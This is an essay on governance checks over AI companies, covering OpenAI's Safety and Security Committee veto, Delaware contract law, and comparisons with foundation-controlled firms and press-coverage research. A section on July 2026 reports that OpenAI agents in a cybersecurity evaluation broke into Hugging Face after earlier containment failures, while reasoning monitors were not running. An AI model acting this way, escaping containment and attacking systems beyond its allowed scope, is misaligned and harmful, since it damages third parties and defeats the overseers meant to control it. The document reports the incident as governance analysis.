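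The ruling alarmed lawyers because investors in many companies relied on similar contracts, and the Delaware legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of the state's corporation law, in force since August 2024, allows a company to promise current or future stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. The company must receive something in return, and the contract can't include a restriction that would be unlawful in the company's charter. Directors who sign or carry out such a contract still owe their fiduciary duties.

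Dozens of law professors opposed the change. A charter amendment normally needs stockholder approval, but under the new section directors can give away much of their own authority without it. Supporters answered that investors had used these agreements for years and needed to know that courts would enforce them. At a private company, the loss of transparency seems the more serious problem, because outsiders may never learn that the contract exists.

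The statute did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the bank appealed. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court reasoned that even if the terms broke the law, they were "voidable" rather than "void", so the usual time limits applied. The fund had waited about nine years. The court did not decide whether Laster had read the law correctly. That question matters less for contracts signed since 2024 because the statute permits such terms.

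Founders' control still leads to lawsuits, especially when founders add it late. The Legal 500 notes that the founders of the internet company Cloudflare are in the Court of Chancery because they tried to add such control seven years after the fact. It advises other founders to write their powers into the charter before selling shares to the public.

The Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve some of OpenAI Group's actions. Laster's reasoning might have exposed that contract to challenge, but Section 122(18), added by the 2024 law, seems to allow it because the Foundation is a stockholder. However, the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, and nine people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The commitments to California and Delaware limit the changes they could agree to.

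### The Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as one of its members. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter became chair and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano has since joined. If nobody else has joined or left, three of the committee's five members also sit on the board of the company it oversees.

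Under the restructuring agreements, the committee oversees the safety and security of OpenAI's model development and deployment. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. Not For Private Gain describes this power as an effective approval right. But OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". The campaign asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

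The wording determines what happens when the committee is slow or uncertain. The model is held back if OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a release, but it goes out if the committee has to object to stop it. Kolter's testimony in the trial of Musk's lawsuit suggests that releases wait for the committee, at least in practice. He said that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" on two occasions, and that on many others its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed a model. He also said that nobody pushed back when the committee used its authority.

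His testimony is the best public evidence that the veto works, because it shows that the committee has used its power and that managers have complied. But OpenAI has not identified the models or published the committee's reasons, and the length of the delays is unknown. Managers may have complied because they respect the committee, or only because the delays were short and did them little harm. A better test would be a long delay to an important product while a competitor was releasing its own.

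Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained today than they were in 2023. His paper argues that the four directors who dismissed Altman harmed both investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. Three of the four lost their seats and Altman got his job back, which gives this view some support.

Vetoing a release is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so it is easier to do. It doesn't threaten anyone's job or give the whole staff a reason to leave, and the committee can lift the veto once the company has fixed the problem. Kolter's two delays caused no visible crisis, while the 2023 dismissal nearly led most of the staff to leave. However, the committee members, like the directors of 2023, can decide to do nothing, and almost nobody outside the company would know.

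### What the committee knew in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. There is no public sign that the committee's veto did anything to prevent it. OpenAI was still testing the models, so the committee had no release to delay. Its remit also covers development, and on a broad reading of "safety and security" it could have ordered a halt to the tests, but only if it had known that something was wrong.

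Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its agents. Some employees had noticed warning signs as early as May. On June 27, the staff handling the problem connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". A committee with the power to stop unsafe work would want to make that kind of judgement itself, or at least hear about it promptly. After a further problem, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

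Managers also could not have told the committee about the break-in straight away, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations, so they could not have warned anyone.

The committee had few ways to find out for itself about a decision that staff made during a test, since its members are part-time directors and the Foundation has no known staff to help them oversee the company. Kolter has access to the company's board meetings and papers, but he sees only what managers bring to the board, so he would not have learned of such a decision unless someone reported it. Christiano, who has the technical background to ask about such tests, joined two months later.

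OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. The committee is the natural body for this job, but a full investigation would have to examine why the committee did not know more, or what it did if it knew. Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee had the resources.

Employees may not have known when to involve the committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety document, an internal staff group judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. In August 2026 OpenAI promised a new version.

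The new version could require staff to report any containment failure to the committee within a day and to pause the affected tests until the committee agreed to restart them. A missed report would then be a clear breach, and the tests would stay paused while the committee was unsure. Without technical staff of their own, part-time directors would probably either approve every restart or delay a lot of harmless work.

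## Trusts and foundations that choose boards in other industries

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust have little experience choosing company boards. Some companies that sell ice cream, chocolate, medicine and news have had similar arrangements for decades, and several have had a serious dispute over them.

| Company | Who appoints directors | Who can remove them | What tested the arrangement | Result |
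|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors chose their own successors; the owner filled two seats | Only a majority of the independent directors, until the owner changed the rules in 2025 | The board's 2021 decision to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory | The owner overrode the decision and later replaced the directors |
| Hershey | The Hershey Trust, with about 80 percent of the votes | The Hershey Trust | The trustees' plan to sell the company in 2002 | A court stopped the sale and most trustees left |
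| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation, with about 77 percent of the votes; employees elect some | The Foundation, except for the employees' directors | A disagreement over the board's membership in 2025 | All seven independent directors left |
| Thomson Reuters | The Thomson family's holding company | The same holding company | The 2008 merger that created the company | The trustees waived a limit on ownership |

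### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the ice cream maker's social mission to an independent board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs the terms. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and the other nine belonged to independent directors who elected each other and the chair. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The board was responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought damaging. Conflict was likely from the start because some decisions, such as where to sell ice cream, involved both the business and the mission.

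For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. In 2008 the board objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and by its own account Unilever backed down.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory was inconsistent with its values, so it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the 1980s. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board said publicly that it had not agreed to this.

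At least six American states with laws against boycotts of Israel then told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone had $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the Hebrew version of the trademark. Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. Under a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides soon disagreed about her choices, and the board sued again in November 2024. It also accused Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza.

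Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of 19.9 percent. The 2000 agreement barred Unilever from removing an independent director of Ben & Jerry's unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing, according to a court filing, Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). Magnum instead changed who could serve, with new bylaws that limited directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported that three more had until December 23 to complete training, accept the new terms and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge". They resigned instead. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining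 two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

The former directors challenged these changes in court. On August 21, 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, Stempel reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. The judge held that the 2000 agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. But the directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the court has not yet decided whether Magnum's method was lawful.

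Days later, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights, social justice and free speech. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said the company had added them improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026)). In September Magnum filed claims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour, appointing friends to the board, and channelling about $350,000 from the company's foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called the claims an attempt to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights. By late October Cohen and his co-founder Jerry Greenfield were exploring a plan to transfer the brand to its employees, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.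 Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale.

The company still campaigns. In September it told Food Processing that it had recently criticised the Trump administration over postal voting and launched an "anti-authoritarianism" flavour (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). But its owner now decides how far the campaigning goes, which the 2000 agreement was meant to prevent.

The independent directors' protection failed because they owned no shares and couldn't stop the owner from rewriting the bylaws. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are safer in this respect because they appoint directors through special shares, and a stockholder can go to court to defend its voting rights. Individual directors are more exposed because Delaware law allows a company's charter or bylaws to set qualifications for directors. A term limit or a code of conduct could in principle disqualify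 someone the Foundation or the Trust wanted to keep, so both should have a veto over any new qualification.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, gave most of his fortune to a trust that supports a boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The trustees choose their own successors and control the Hershey Company's board through shares with extra votes. Their legal duty is to the school, and for most of the trust's history this has meant making sure the company kept paying dividends.

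In 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, which is dangerously concentrated for any charity. In July the public learned that the trustees were considering selling the whole company. Workers and townspeople protested that a new owner would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the local court that supervises trusts to stop the sale, and the court temporarily blocked it in September. By then the chewing gum company Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion. On September 17 the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon the sale. Most of them left the board within months, and the state legislature passed a law that makes it harder for a charitable trust to sell a company it controls.

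Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the cost of stopping the sale in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) by comparing Hershey's share price with the price predicted from the wider market. The price rose by more than 25 percent on news of the possible sale and fell by nearly 12 percent when the trustees gave up. They concluded that stopping the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, of which the trust lost roughly $850 million. The estimate leaves out whatever the town would have lost if a buyer had closed factories, so it can't show that the intervention was a mistake overall. But the school, the charity's intended beneficiary, bore a large loss from a decision that mainly helped other people.

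Attorneys general also supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. In Pennsylvania, the attorney general acted within weeks on behalf of voters who cared about local jobs. A future attorney general of California might similarly want to protect OpenAI's jobs and tax payments in the state, which could conflict with a safety decision that slowed the company down. Critics usually worry instead that these officials will do too little.

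### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77 percent of the votes, so it elects every director except those whom employees choose under Danish law. A Danish government agency supervises such foundations and can remove their board members for seriously neglecting their duties.

By 2025 Eli Lilly had overtaken Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy, in the market for weight-loss drugs, and Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. The company replaced its chief executive that summer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation then asked for a much larger change to the board than the directors wanted. On October 21 the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would not stand for re-election. Shareholders elected replacements on November 14, and the Foundation's chair,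 Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became the company's chair.

Some other investors objected to one person chairing both boards, but their votes couldn't change the outcome. The departing directors had met the usual tests of independence, but the shareholder that elected them could still replace them, and did so 24 days after the announcement.

Novo Nordisk's case shows how quickly an appointing body can change a board when it wants to. The OpenAI Foundation has similar legal power over OpenAI Group, but the overlap between their boards would make it hard to do the same. Neither foundation has yet used this power to put a mission ahead of profit. The dispute at Novo Nordisk was about how to recover sales, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the other investors wanted much the same result.

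### Thomson Reuters

Since 1941, the Reuters news agency has had principles that commit it to independence and freedom from bias, and forbid any single interest or faction from controlling it. When the company first listed its shares in 1984, it gave a special "founders share" to a separate company run by trustees. This share does not choose directors and normally has little effect, but it carries enough votes to defeat anyone who tries to gain control without the trustees' approval. A person or group needs that approval to hold 15 percent or more of the votes.

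An unusually broad committee nominates the trustees. It has included judges of the European Court of Human Rights and representatives of press associations, so neither the company nor the sitting trustees fully control who joins.

In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53 percent of the combined business, far above the limit. The trustees had the right to refuse, but they agreed to an exception for Woodbridge as long as the Thomson family controlled it. In return, Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles. The trustees' chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive on its own.

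Reuters has kept its reputation for careful reporting since then, but its independence now depends partly on the family's good behaviour. There is no public record of the trustees ever using the founders share's votes against an owner. As their experience illustrates, any veto, including the one held by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, works only if its holder is willing to accept the consequences of refusing. The founders share has an advantage over the committee's veto because a 15 percent limit is easy to check, while people can argue for months about whether a model is safe enough.

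### Research on companies that foundations own

More than a thousand Danish foundations own businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. The evidence, much of it from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues, mostly contradicts economists' expectation that such companies would do badly because nobody on a foundation's board gets richer when the company does well. Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) and found that those controlled by foundations did at least as well as the others.

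By a widely quoted estimate from Thomsen's research, about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies also borrow less and replace their managers less often. They may replace managers less often because the foundations are patient or because they supervise weakly.

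Selection probably explains a good part of the survival figure. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so few businesses that fail early ever become foundation-owned. Many foundations' charters also discourage or forbid a sale, while an ordinary company that a competitor buys and absorbs disappears from the statistics, even if its owners did very well from the deal. A fair test would compare similar companies of the same age, some of which became foundation-owned for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Denmark's tax rules and public supervision of foundations may also matter, and neither exists in the same form in Delaware.

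Comparing foundation-owned companies with each other avoids some of these problems and is more useful for judging OpenAI. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 such companies in Denmark between 2003 and 2008. Companies whose boards were more separate from their foundations' boards were more profitable. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a foundation's directors judge a company more clearly when they don't also run it. The causal claim is uncertain, because more profitable companies might also be readier to accept a separate board. Still, the study gives OpenAI a reason besides safety to reduce the overlap between its boards.

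All this research measures profit and survival. It can't show whether a foundation would give up a large profit to protect outsiders, because most Danish foundations never face that choice.

### Fried and Reiter's case for a termination rule

Fried and Reiter separate OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's from companies like Hershey and Novo Nordisk for this reason. The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation need their companies' dividends, so they want roughly what other investors want. At the three other companies, people whom investors did not choose may have to sacrifice profit for a mission. Fried and Reiter call these people guardians. Their argument runs as follows:

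1. A goal such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company can't write a contract that rewards guardians for achieving it.
2. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. They may therefore do too much, as well as too little, which is what critics usually fear.
3. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI. In both cases the guardians harmed investors or put them at serious risk.
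4. In both cases they also defeated their own mission. Ben & Jerry's ice cream now has a permanent seller in the occupied territories, and Altman returned to OpenAI while several researchers concerned about safety left.
5. Guardians who know that a large majority of investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions.

They conclude that a company with such guardians is safer for investors if it has a termination rule like Anthropic's, and they predict that few companies will adopt guardians without such a rule. Fried disclosed that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

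The claim about harm to investors is weaker than the headlines suggest. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period around the 2021 announcement, but the company published disappointing results at the same time, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a fall of $20 to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure separates the effect of the boycott from that of rising costs and investors' other complaints about Unilever. OpenAI's investors came close to a disaster, but the company was worth far more two years later.

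The claim that the guardians defeated their own mission is more persuasive, especially for Ben & Jerry's. If the board had done nothing, Zinger would have gone on selling ice cream in the settlements under a licence that the company could decline to renew. The board's decision led Unilever to give him the rights permanently. But this happened because Unilever, not the board, controlled the chief executive and what happened to the trademark. At OpenAI, the directors lost because the staff could all leave for Microsoft. In both cases the guardians had the authority to act but too little power to make their decisions hold.

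A termination rule would not have given them that power. It would have helped investors by letting them end the dispute sooner, but it would help the mission only if it led the guardians to drop a hopeless plan before announcing it. Better preparation could do that as well. For example, before dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors could have found a successor the staff would accept.

### Three cases and a circular safeguard

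The comparison rests on very few cases, as Fried and Reiter admit. Two companies had guardians whom investors could not dismiss, and both had a crisis. But at Ben & Jerry's the crisis came after two decades without open conflict, and the owner has since removed the guardians anyway. Fried and Reiter point out that both sides had acted for more than four years as if the owner could not do this.

Anthropic is the only company with a termination rule, and its lack of a crisis is poor evidence that the rule works. Fried and Reiter list other possible explanations, such as the company's youth and the particular people involved. A simpler explanation is that directors chosen by the Trust did not form a majority until April 2026, so for nearly all of Anthropic's history they could not have done anything drastic over the other directors' objections. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was still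 untested, and that ten or fifteen years of success might persuade others to copy it.

The more serious objection is that guardians exist partly to restrain investors. Suppose a safety test suggests a 2 percent chance that a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe, and the guardians want six more months of tests while competitors release similar models. The delay might cost investors tens of billions of dollars, and most of them could honestly believe the danger is exaggerated. Guardians who expected to lose their positions over the delay might settle for six weeks. Fried and Reiter accept that a termination rule makes guardians more likely to do too little, but they argue that investors would not use it when humanity was really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. That may be true of an obvious danger, but boards usually have to decide while the danger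 is still in dispute.

They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies achieve much, since rivals will pursue any profitable project those companies abandon. This is a good argument about a capability everyone is close to having, but a weaker one about harms that come from a company's own carelessness. If guardians had prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, no rival would have carried out the same attack to win customers.

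Trustees and foundation directors need someone who can remove them, because a self-appointed group can become foolish or corrupt, but that need not be the investors. Danish foundations answer to a public agency, and charitable trustees in Pennsylvania answer to a court. The Hershey case shows that officials have interests of their own, so a better rule would require a judge to find serious neglect or misconduct before anyone lost a seat. OpenAI's Foundation is already close to this arrangement, since the attorneys general can take its directors to court. No public official has a comparable role at Anthropic.

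## How press coverage can influence a board

Press coverage is one of the few outside checks on Anthropic's trustees, but journalists have no legal power over any board. They can't elect or remove directors, or sue them for neglecting their duties. An article changes what a board does only by changing what the directors know or worry about, or what other people do.

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, treat this as a calculation about getting caught. A manager will refrain from a tempting but harmful decision if

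*B* < *p*₁*R*₁ + *p*₂*R*₂ + … + *qF*

where *B* is the manager's private benefit. For each group whose opinion matters to the manager, *p* is the chance that it learns of the decision and believes the report, and *R* is the cost of losing its respect. The last term is the chance of official punishment, *q*, times the size of the penalty, *F*.

Suppose an executive would gain 10 by hiding a failed safety test to protect a launch date. Investors would impose a penalty of 20 if they found out, and future employers a penalty of 30, but each group has only a 10 percent chance of finding out. A regulator has a 5 percent chance of imposing a penalty of 40. The expected penalty is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, less than the gain of 10, so the executive hides the test. If reporters start asking questions and the first two chances rise to 50 percent, the expected penalty becomes 10 + 15 + 2 = 27, and the executive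 would lose more than they gain by hiding the test.

Coverage can raise any of the terms on the right-hand side. But if its readers have no power over the manager, *R* is zero for all of them and even heavy coverage has no effect.

### Directors' reputations

Press coverage can influence directors through their reputations if they want something from its readers, such as another board seat, and care more about those readers than about whoever appointed them. Bad coverage seems to affect careers. In *The Power of the Pen Reconsidered*, Liu, McConnell and Xu (2017) studied retired chief executives of about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies. They found that the outside board seats these executives held after retirement varied with the amount and tone of the coverage their companies had received while they were in charge.

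This shows that bad press does harm, but not that anyone behaved better to avoid it. Dyck and colleagues point out that concern for their careers can also make directors more compliant when they owe their seats to managers.

### Investors who sell or vote

Selling shares influences a board only if enough investors sell to lower the share price and the lower price hurts the directors or the company, for example when it needs to raise money. Voting works only if the investors who object have enough votes. Investors also react very unevenly to misconduct. Carberry's *How the media influence investors' reactions to corporate misconduct* contrasts Volkswagen, whose share price collapsed in the week after its emissions scandal broke in 2015, with General Motors, whose price fell only 1.8 percent in the week after reports of faulty ignition switches in 2014.

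The most encouraging evidence comes from BusinessWeek's lists of America's worst boards, published in 1996, 1997 and 2000. Joe, Louis and Robinson concluded in *Managers' and Investors' Responses to Media Exposure of Board Ineffectiveness* (2009) that the exposure forced companies to take corrective action and made their shareholders richer. According to Talking Biz News, 34 of the 50 companies on the lists took visible steps to improve their governance.

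The lists both reflected and influenced investors' opinions. For *The Best and Worst Boards*, Business Week asked many of Wall Street's biggest investors for their views, and these investors could have pressed for the same changes in private. Most boards on a later list were there because of a downturn or a controversy (Business Week), and companies in that position often change their boards anyway.

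Coverage of executive pay seems to have had much less effect. Core, Guay and Larcker (2008), in *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*, matched more than 11,000 articles with the pay of 3,126 chief executives at 2,052 American companies between 1993 and 2001. Reporters were fairly discerning, focusing their negative articles on pay that was high for the company's size and performance. But they also criticised executives for cashing in options granted years earlier, which Core, Guay and Larcker consider sensationalism.

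Chief executives who received negative coverage lost some of their excess pay over the next two years, but unusually high pay tends to fall anyway. Suppose an executive earns $5 million, then $20 million because of a one-off grant of options, then $6 million. The press will probably write about the $20 million, and pay will fall by 70 percent even if nobody on the board reads the articles. Once Core and colleagues allowed for this tendency, the effect of coverage disappeared. Negative coverage also did not make chief executives more likely to lose their jobs. Larcker concluded that the articles were "largely 'fun' reading with no impact" (Stanford GSB's *Excessive Executive Pay Makes Headlines, But So What?*).

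That claim may be slightly too strong. The computer program that sorted the articles recognised only 54 percent of the negative ones in a test sample, and such errors can hide a small effect. Boards that expected criticism may also have held pay down in advance, which the study could not detect.

In *The Role of the Media in Corporate Governance* (2013), Baixiao Liu and John McConnell studied large takeover bids that had lowered the bidder's own share price, a sign that investors disapproved. Managers were more likely to respond to the fall by abandoning the bid if the press had covered the bid heavily and critically. Liu and McConnell think the coverage put the managers' reputations at risk.

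### Officials who can act

Regulators, prosecutors and legislators respond to coverage when they have legal authority over the problem and would look bad if they ignored it. Russia between 1998 and 2002 was an unusually clear test, because its courts did little to protect investors and its managers had little experience of a critical press. Dyck and colleagues collected 98 alleged abuses of outside shareholders from the bulletins of a Moscow investment bank. In one case, an oil company moved a shareholders' meeting to a distant venue on the day of the meeting, so that few investors could get there to vote.

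When the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times covered an abuse, investors got at least partial redress in 59 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent otherwise. Coverage in Russian newspapers made no measurable difference, even in Vedomosti, which the two foreign newspapers published jointly. Who read the coverage therefore seems to have mattered more than how credible it was.

This comparison could mislead, because serious abuses attract both more coverage and more resistance. Dyck and colleagues therefore used the shareholdings of Hermitage, an investment fund that gave foreign reporters evidence against companies it partly owned. Its holdings at the end of 1998 helped predict which later abuses the foreign press would cover, and the coverage they predicted was still associated with more redress. The test is not conclusive, because Hermitage also filed lawsuits and rallied other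 shareholders, which might have led to redress without any coverage.

Of the 28 cases that ended in redress, the main force was a regulator in ten, a politician in four and an existing opponent, such as a lender, in eight. In the other six, the company seems to have backed down on its own. Judging by the percentages, 18 of the 28 had no coverage in either foreign newspaper, so these figures are better evidence of who could reverse an abuse than of what coverage contributed.

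*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, measures the effect of the press by examining what happens after a local newspaper closes. Violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and the penalties for them by 15.2 percent. Local economic conditions did not explain the result, although newspapers often close in places that are already in decline. The study covers offences that regulators punish, so it is better evidence about conduct at factories and shops than about boards.

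### Staff and customers who can leave

Staff and customers can put pressure on a board if they have somewhere else to go and their departure would hurt the company more than giving in would. None of these studies measures this directly. Dyck and colleagues expect reputation to matter most in markets where people buy repeatedly, as they do with AI subscriptions. But people can threaten to leave in support of any cause. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in an effort to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

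### Directors who learn something new

Coverage can also help directors who want to do their job but depend on managers for information. It helps only if it reveals something managers have withheld, the directors believe it, and they have the votes to act. A prominent story also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they had no warning, which matters because they have a legal duty to monitor the company's central risks.

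Journalists discover things that official monitors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission revealed only 6 percent. In a later summary, Dyck and colleagues concluded that the hope of a better reputation gave most people little reason to expose fraud but did motivate journalists in large cases. AI companies attract wide attention, so reporters have good reason to investigate them. The study included only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so it cannot show what share of all frauds the press catches.

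The more recent *Can Social Media Inform Corporate Decisions?*, by Cookson, Niessner and Schiller, compared 6,438 American mergers announced between 2010 and 2021 with posts on StockTwits, a site where investors discuss shares. When sentiment was one standard deviation worse than average, a company was 0.64 percentage points more likely to withdraw from the deal, about a sixth above the usual rate. Long posts about the business predicted withdrawals, but short ones did not.

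Cookson and colleagues think managers were mostly learning from the posts. If fear of criticism explained the pattern, it should have been stronger at badly governed companies and for deals that investors disliked, but it wasn't. The posts became less predictive after early 2021, when speculation over GameStop and similar shares filled such sites with noise. The study is about managers, who usually have more time than outside directors to read detailed criticism.

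### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about who could act on the coverage.

| Study | What the press reported | Who could act on it | Apparent effect of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues, Russia | Abuses of outside shareholders | Regulators, politicians, foreign lenders | More redress |
| Joe and colleagues | Weak boards | Large investors | Changes to boards |
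| Core and colleagues | High executive pay | Mainly the boards that had approved it | None found |
| Liu and McConnell | Takeovers that investors disliked | Managers, under pressure from shareholders | More bids abandoned |
| Heese and colleagues | Local misconduct | Regulators and local residents | More violations once coverage stopped |

Shareholders of American companies had no regular vote on executive pay until 2011, and that vote was only advisory. During the years that Core and colleagues studied, the directors who had agreed to a chief executive's pay were also the people with the most power to cut it. In the Russian cases, by contrast, a critical article could reach a regulator or foreign lender who had not caused the problem and could do something about it.

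The other difficulty is that companies with heavy coverage tend to be bigger, in trouble or both, and many would have changed without any articles. The most convincing studies use coverage that rose or fell for reasons outside the company, such as a fund's old shareholdings or a newspaper's closure.

All of these studies may also miss bad decisions that managers avoided for fear of exposure. In Russia, the proportion of companies accused of a new abuse in a given half-year fell from 15 percent to zero among those Hermitage held at the end of 1998, and from 4 percent to under 1 percent among the rest. Managers may have learned to fear the foreign press, although Russia was also recovering from a financial crisis at the time.

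### What this predicts for AI companies

One way to apply the formula is to identify who has power over the directors, then ask whether coverage would influence those people. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes, so coverage that turned every other shareholder against a director would not change the election result. Coverage can influence the board only through Zuckerberg's own concerns, including the share price, or through officials, staff and customers. A director who resigns in protest may create more bad publicity, but Zuckerberg can choose the replacement. Elon Musk is in the same position at SpaceX.

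At Anthropic, four trustees control most of the board, so a story may need to convince only a few people. They have no financial stake, so a fall in the share price would have little influence on them, but they have outside reputations to protect and a right to ask the company for information. If a reporter revealed that a safety test had failed, the trustees would know what to ask for, so coverage with specific new facts should influence them more than general criticism. Their openness to persuasion could also be a weakness, because in a dispute over the chief executive, founders or investors could give reporters their own version of events, as Hermitage did in Russia.

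The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group overlap so much that press criticism of the company's board is mostly criticism of the Foundation's own board members. Only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could raise a published concern without having their own record on the company's board to defend.

A private company has no daily share price, and its investors often can't sell quickly. They still read the news before putting in more money, so coverage should matter most shortly before a company raises funds or lists its shares. The Russian companies were probably sensitive to coverage because they badly wanted to return to foreign capital markets after the 1998 default. OpenAI is likely to be more responsive while it prepares for a listing than in a year when it doesn't need new money. The press has less to report about a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which discloses very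 little, and fewer readers could act on the coverage because the company has few customers.

Nonprofits have no shareholders who can vote or sell, so press coverage influences their boards through officials, donors, staff and the directors' concern for their own reputations. The New York Stock Exchange was a nonprofit in 2003, when newspapers revealed that its chairman, Richard Grasso, was due about $140 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission began asking questions, directors who had approved the money turned against Grasso, and he resigned within weeks. New York's attorney general later sued under the state's nonprofit law and eventually lost, so the publicity had more effect than the lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected, which gives them a reason to notice stories about OpenAI.

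Press coverage won't necessarily make AI companies safer. Dyck and Zingales, in an earlier paper also called *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, argue that the press pushes managers towards what is socially acceptable, which may not be what shareholders want. Investors can push in the opposite direction. If a newspaper reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had delayed a model for three months, investors might object to the delay rather than the danger.

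Guo, Macaulay and Song (2024), in *The (Mis)Allocation of Corporate News*, found that press coverage is concentrated on the largest companies, but that companies the press rarely covers respond to it most, by raising and investing more money. Those are financial decisions, and a board's response could differ. Still, a first serious article about an obscure AI developer might change more than another about OpenAI.

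### Coverage that protects managers

Coverage can strengthen a chief executive as well as restrain one. Reporters who cover a company need its managers to return calls, grant interviews and share news early, and a reporter who loses that access may lose stories to competitors. Hermitage's chairman exploited this fear by giving one journalist a small piece of a story and warning that someone else would get it in three days if the journalist didn't write anything. A company's press office can use the same tactic. Core and colleagues note that large companies can also withhold advertising, but they cite research that found no sign that heavy advertisers got gentler coverage. AI companies have another commercial tie to the press because some publishers license articles to them. Other publishers have sued them.

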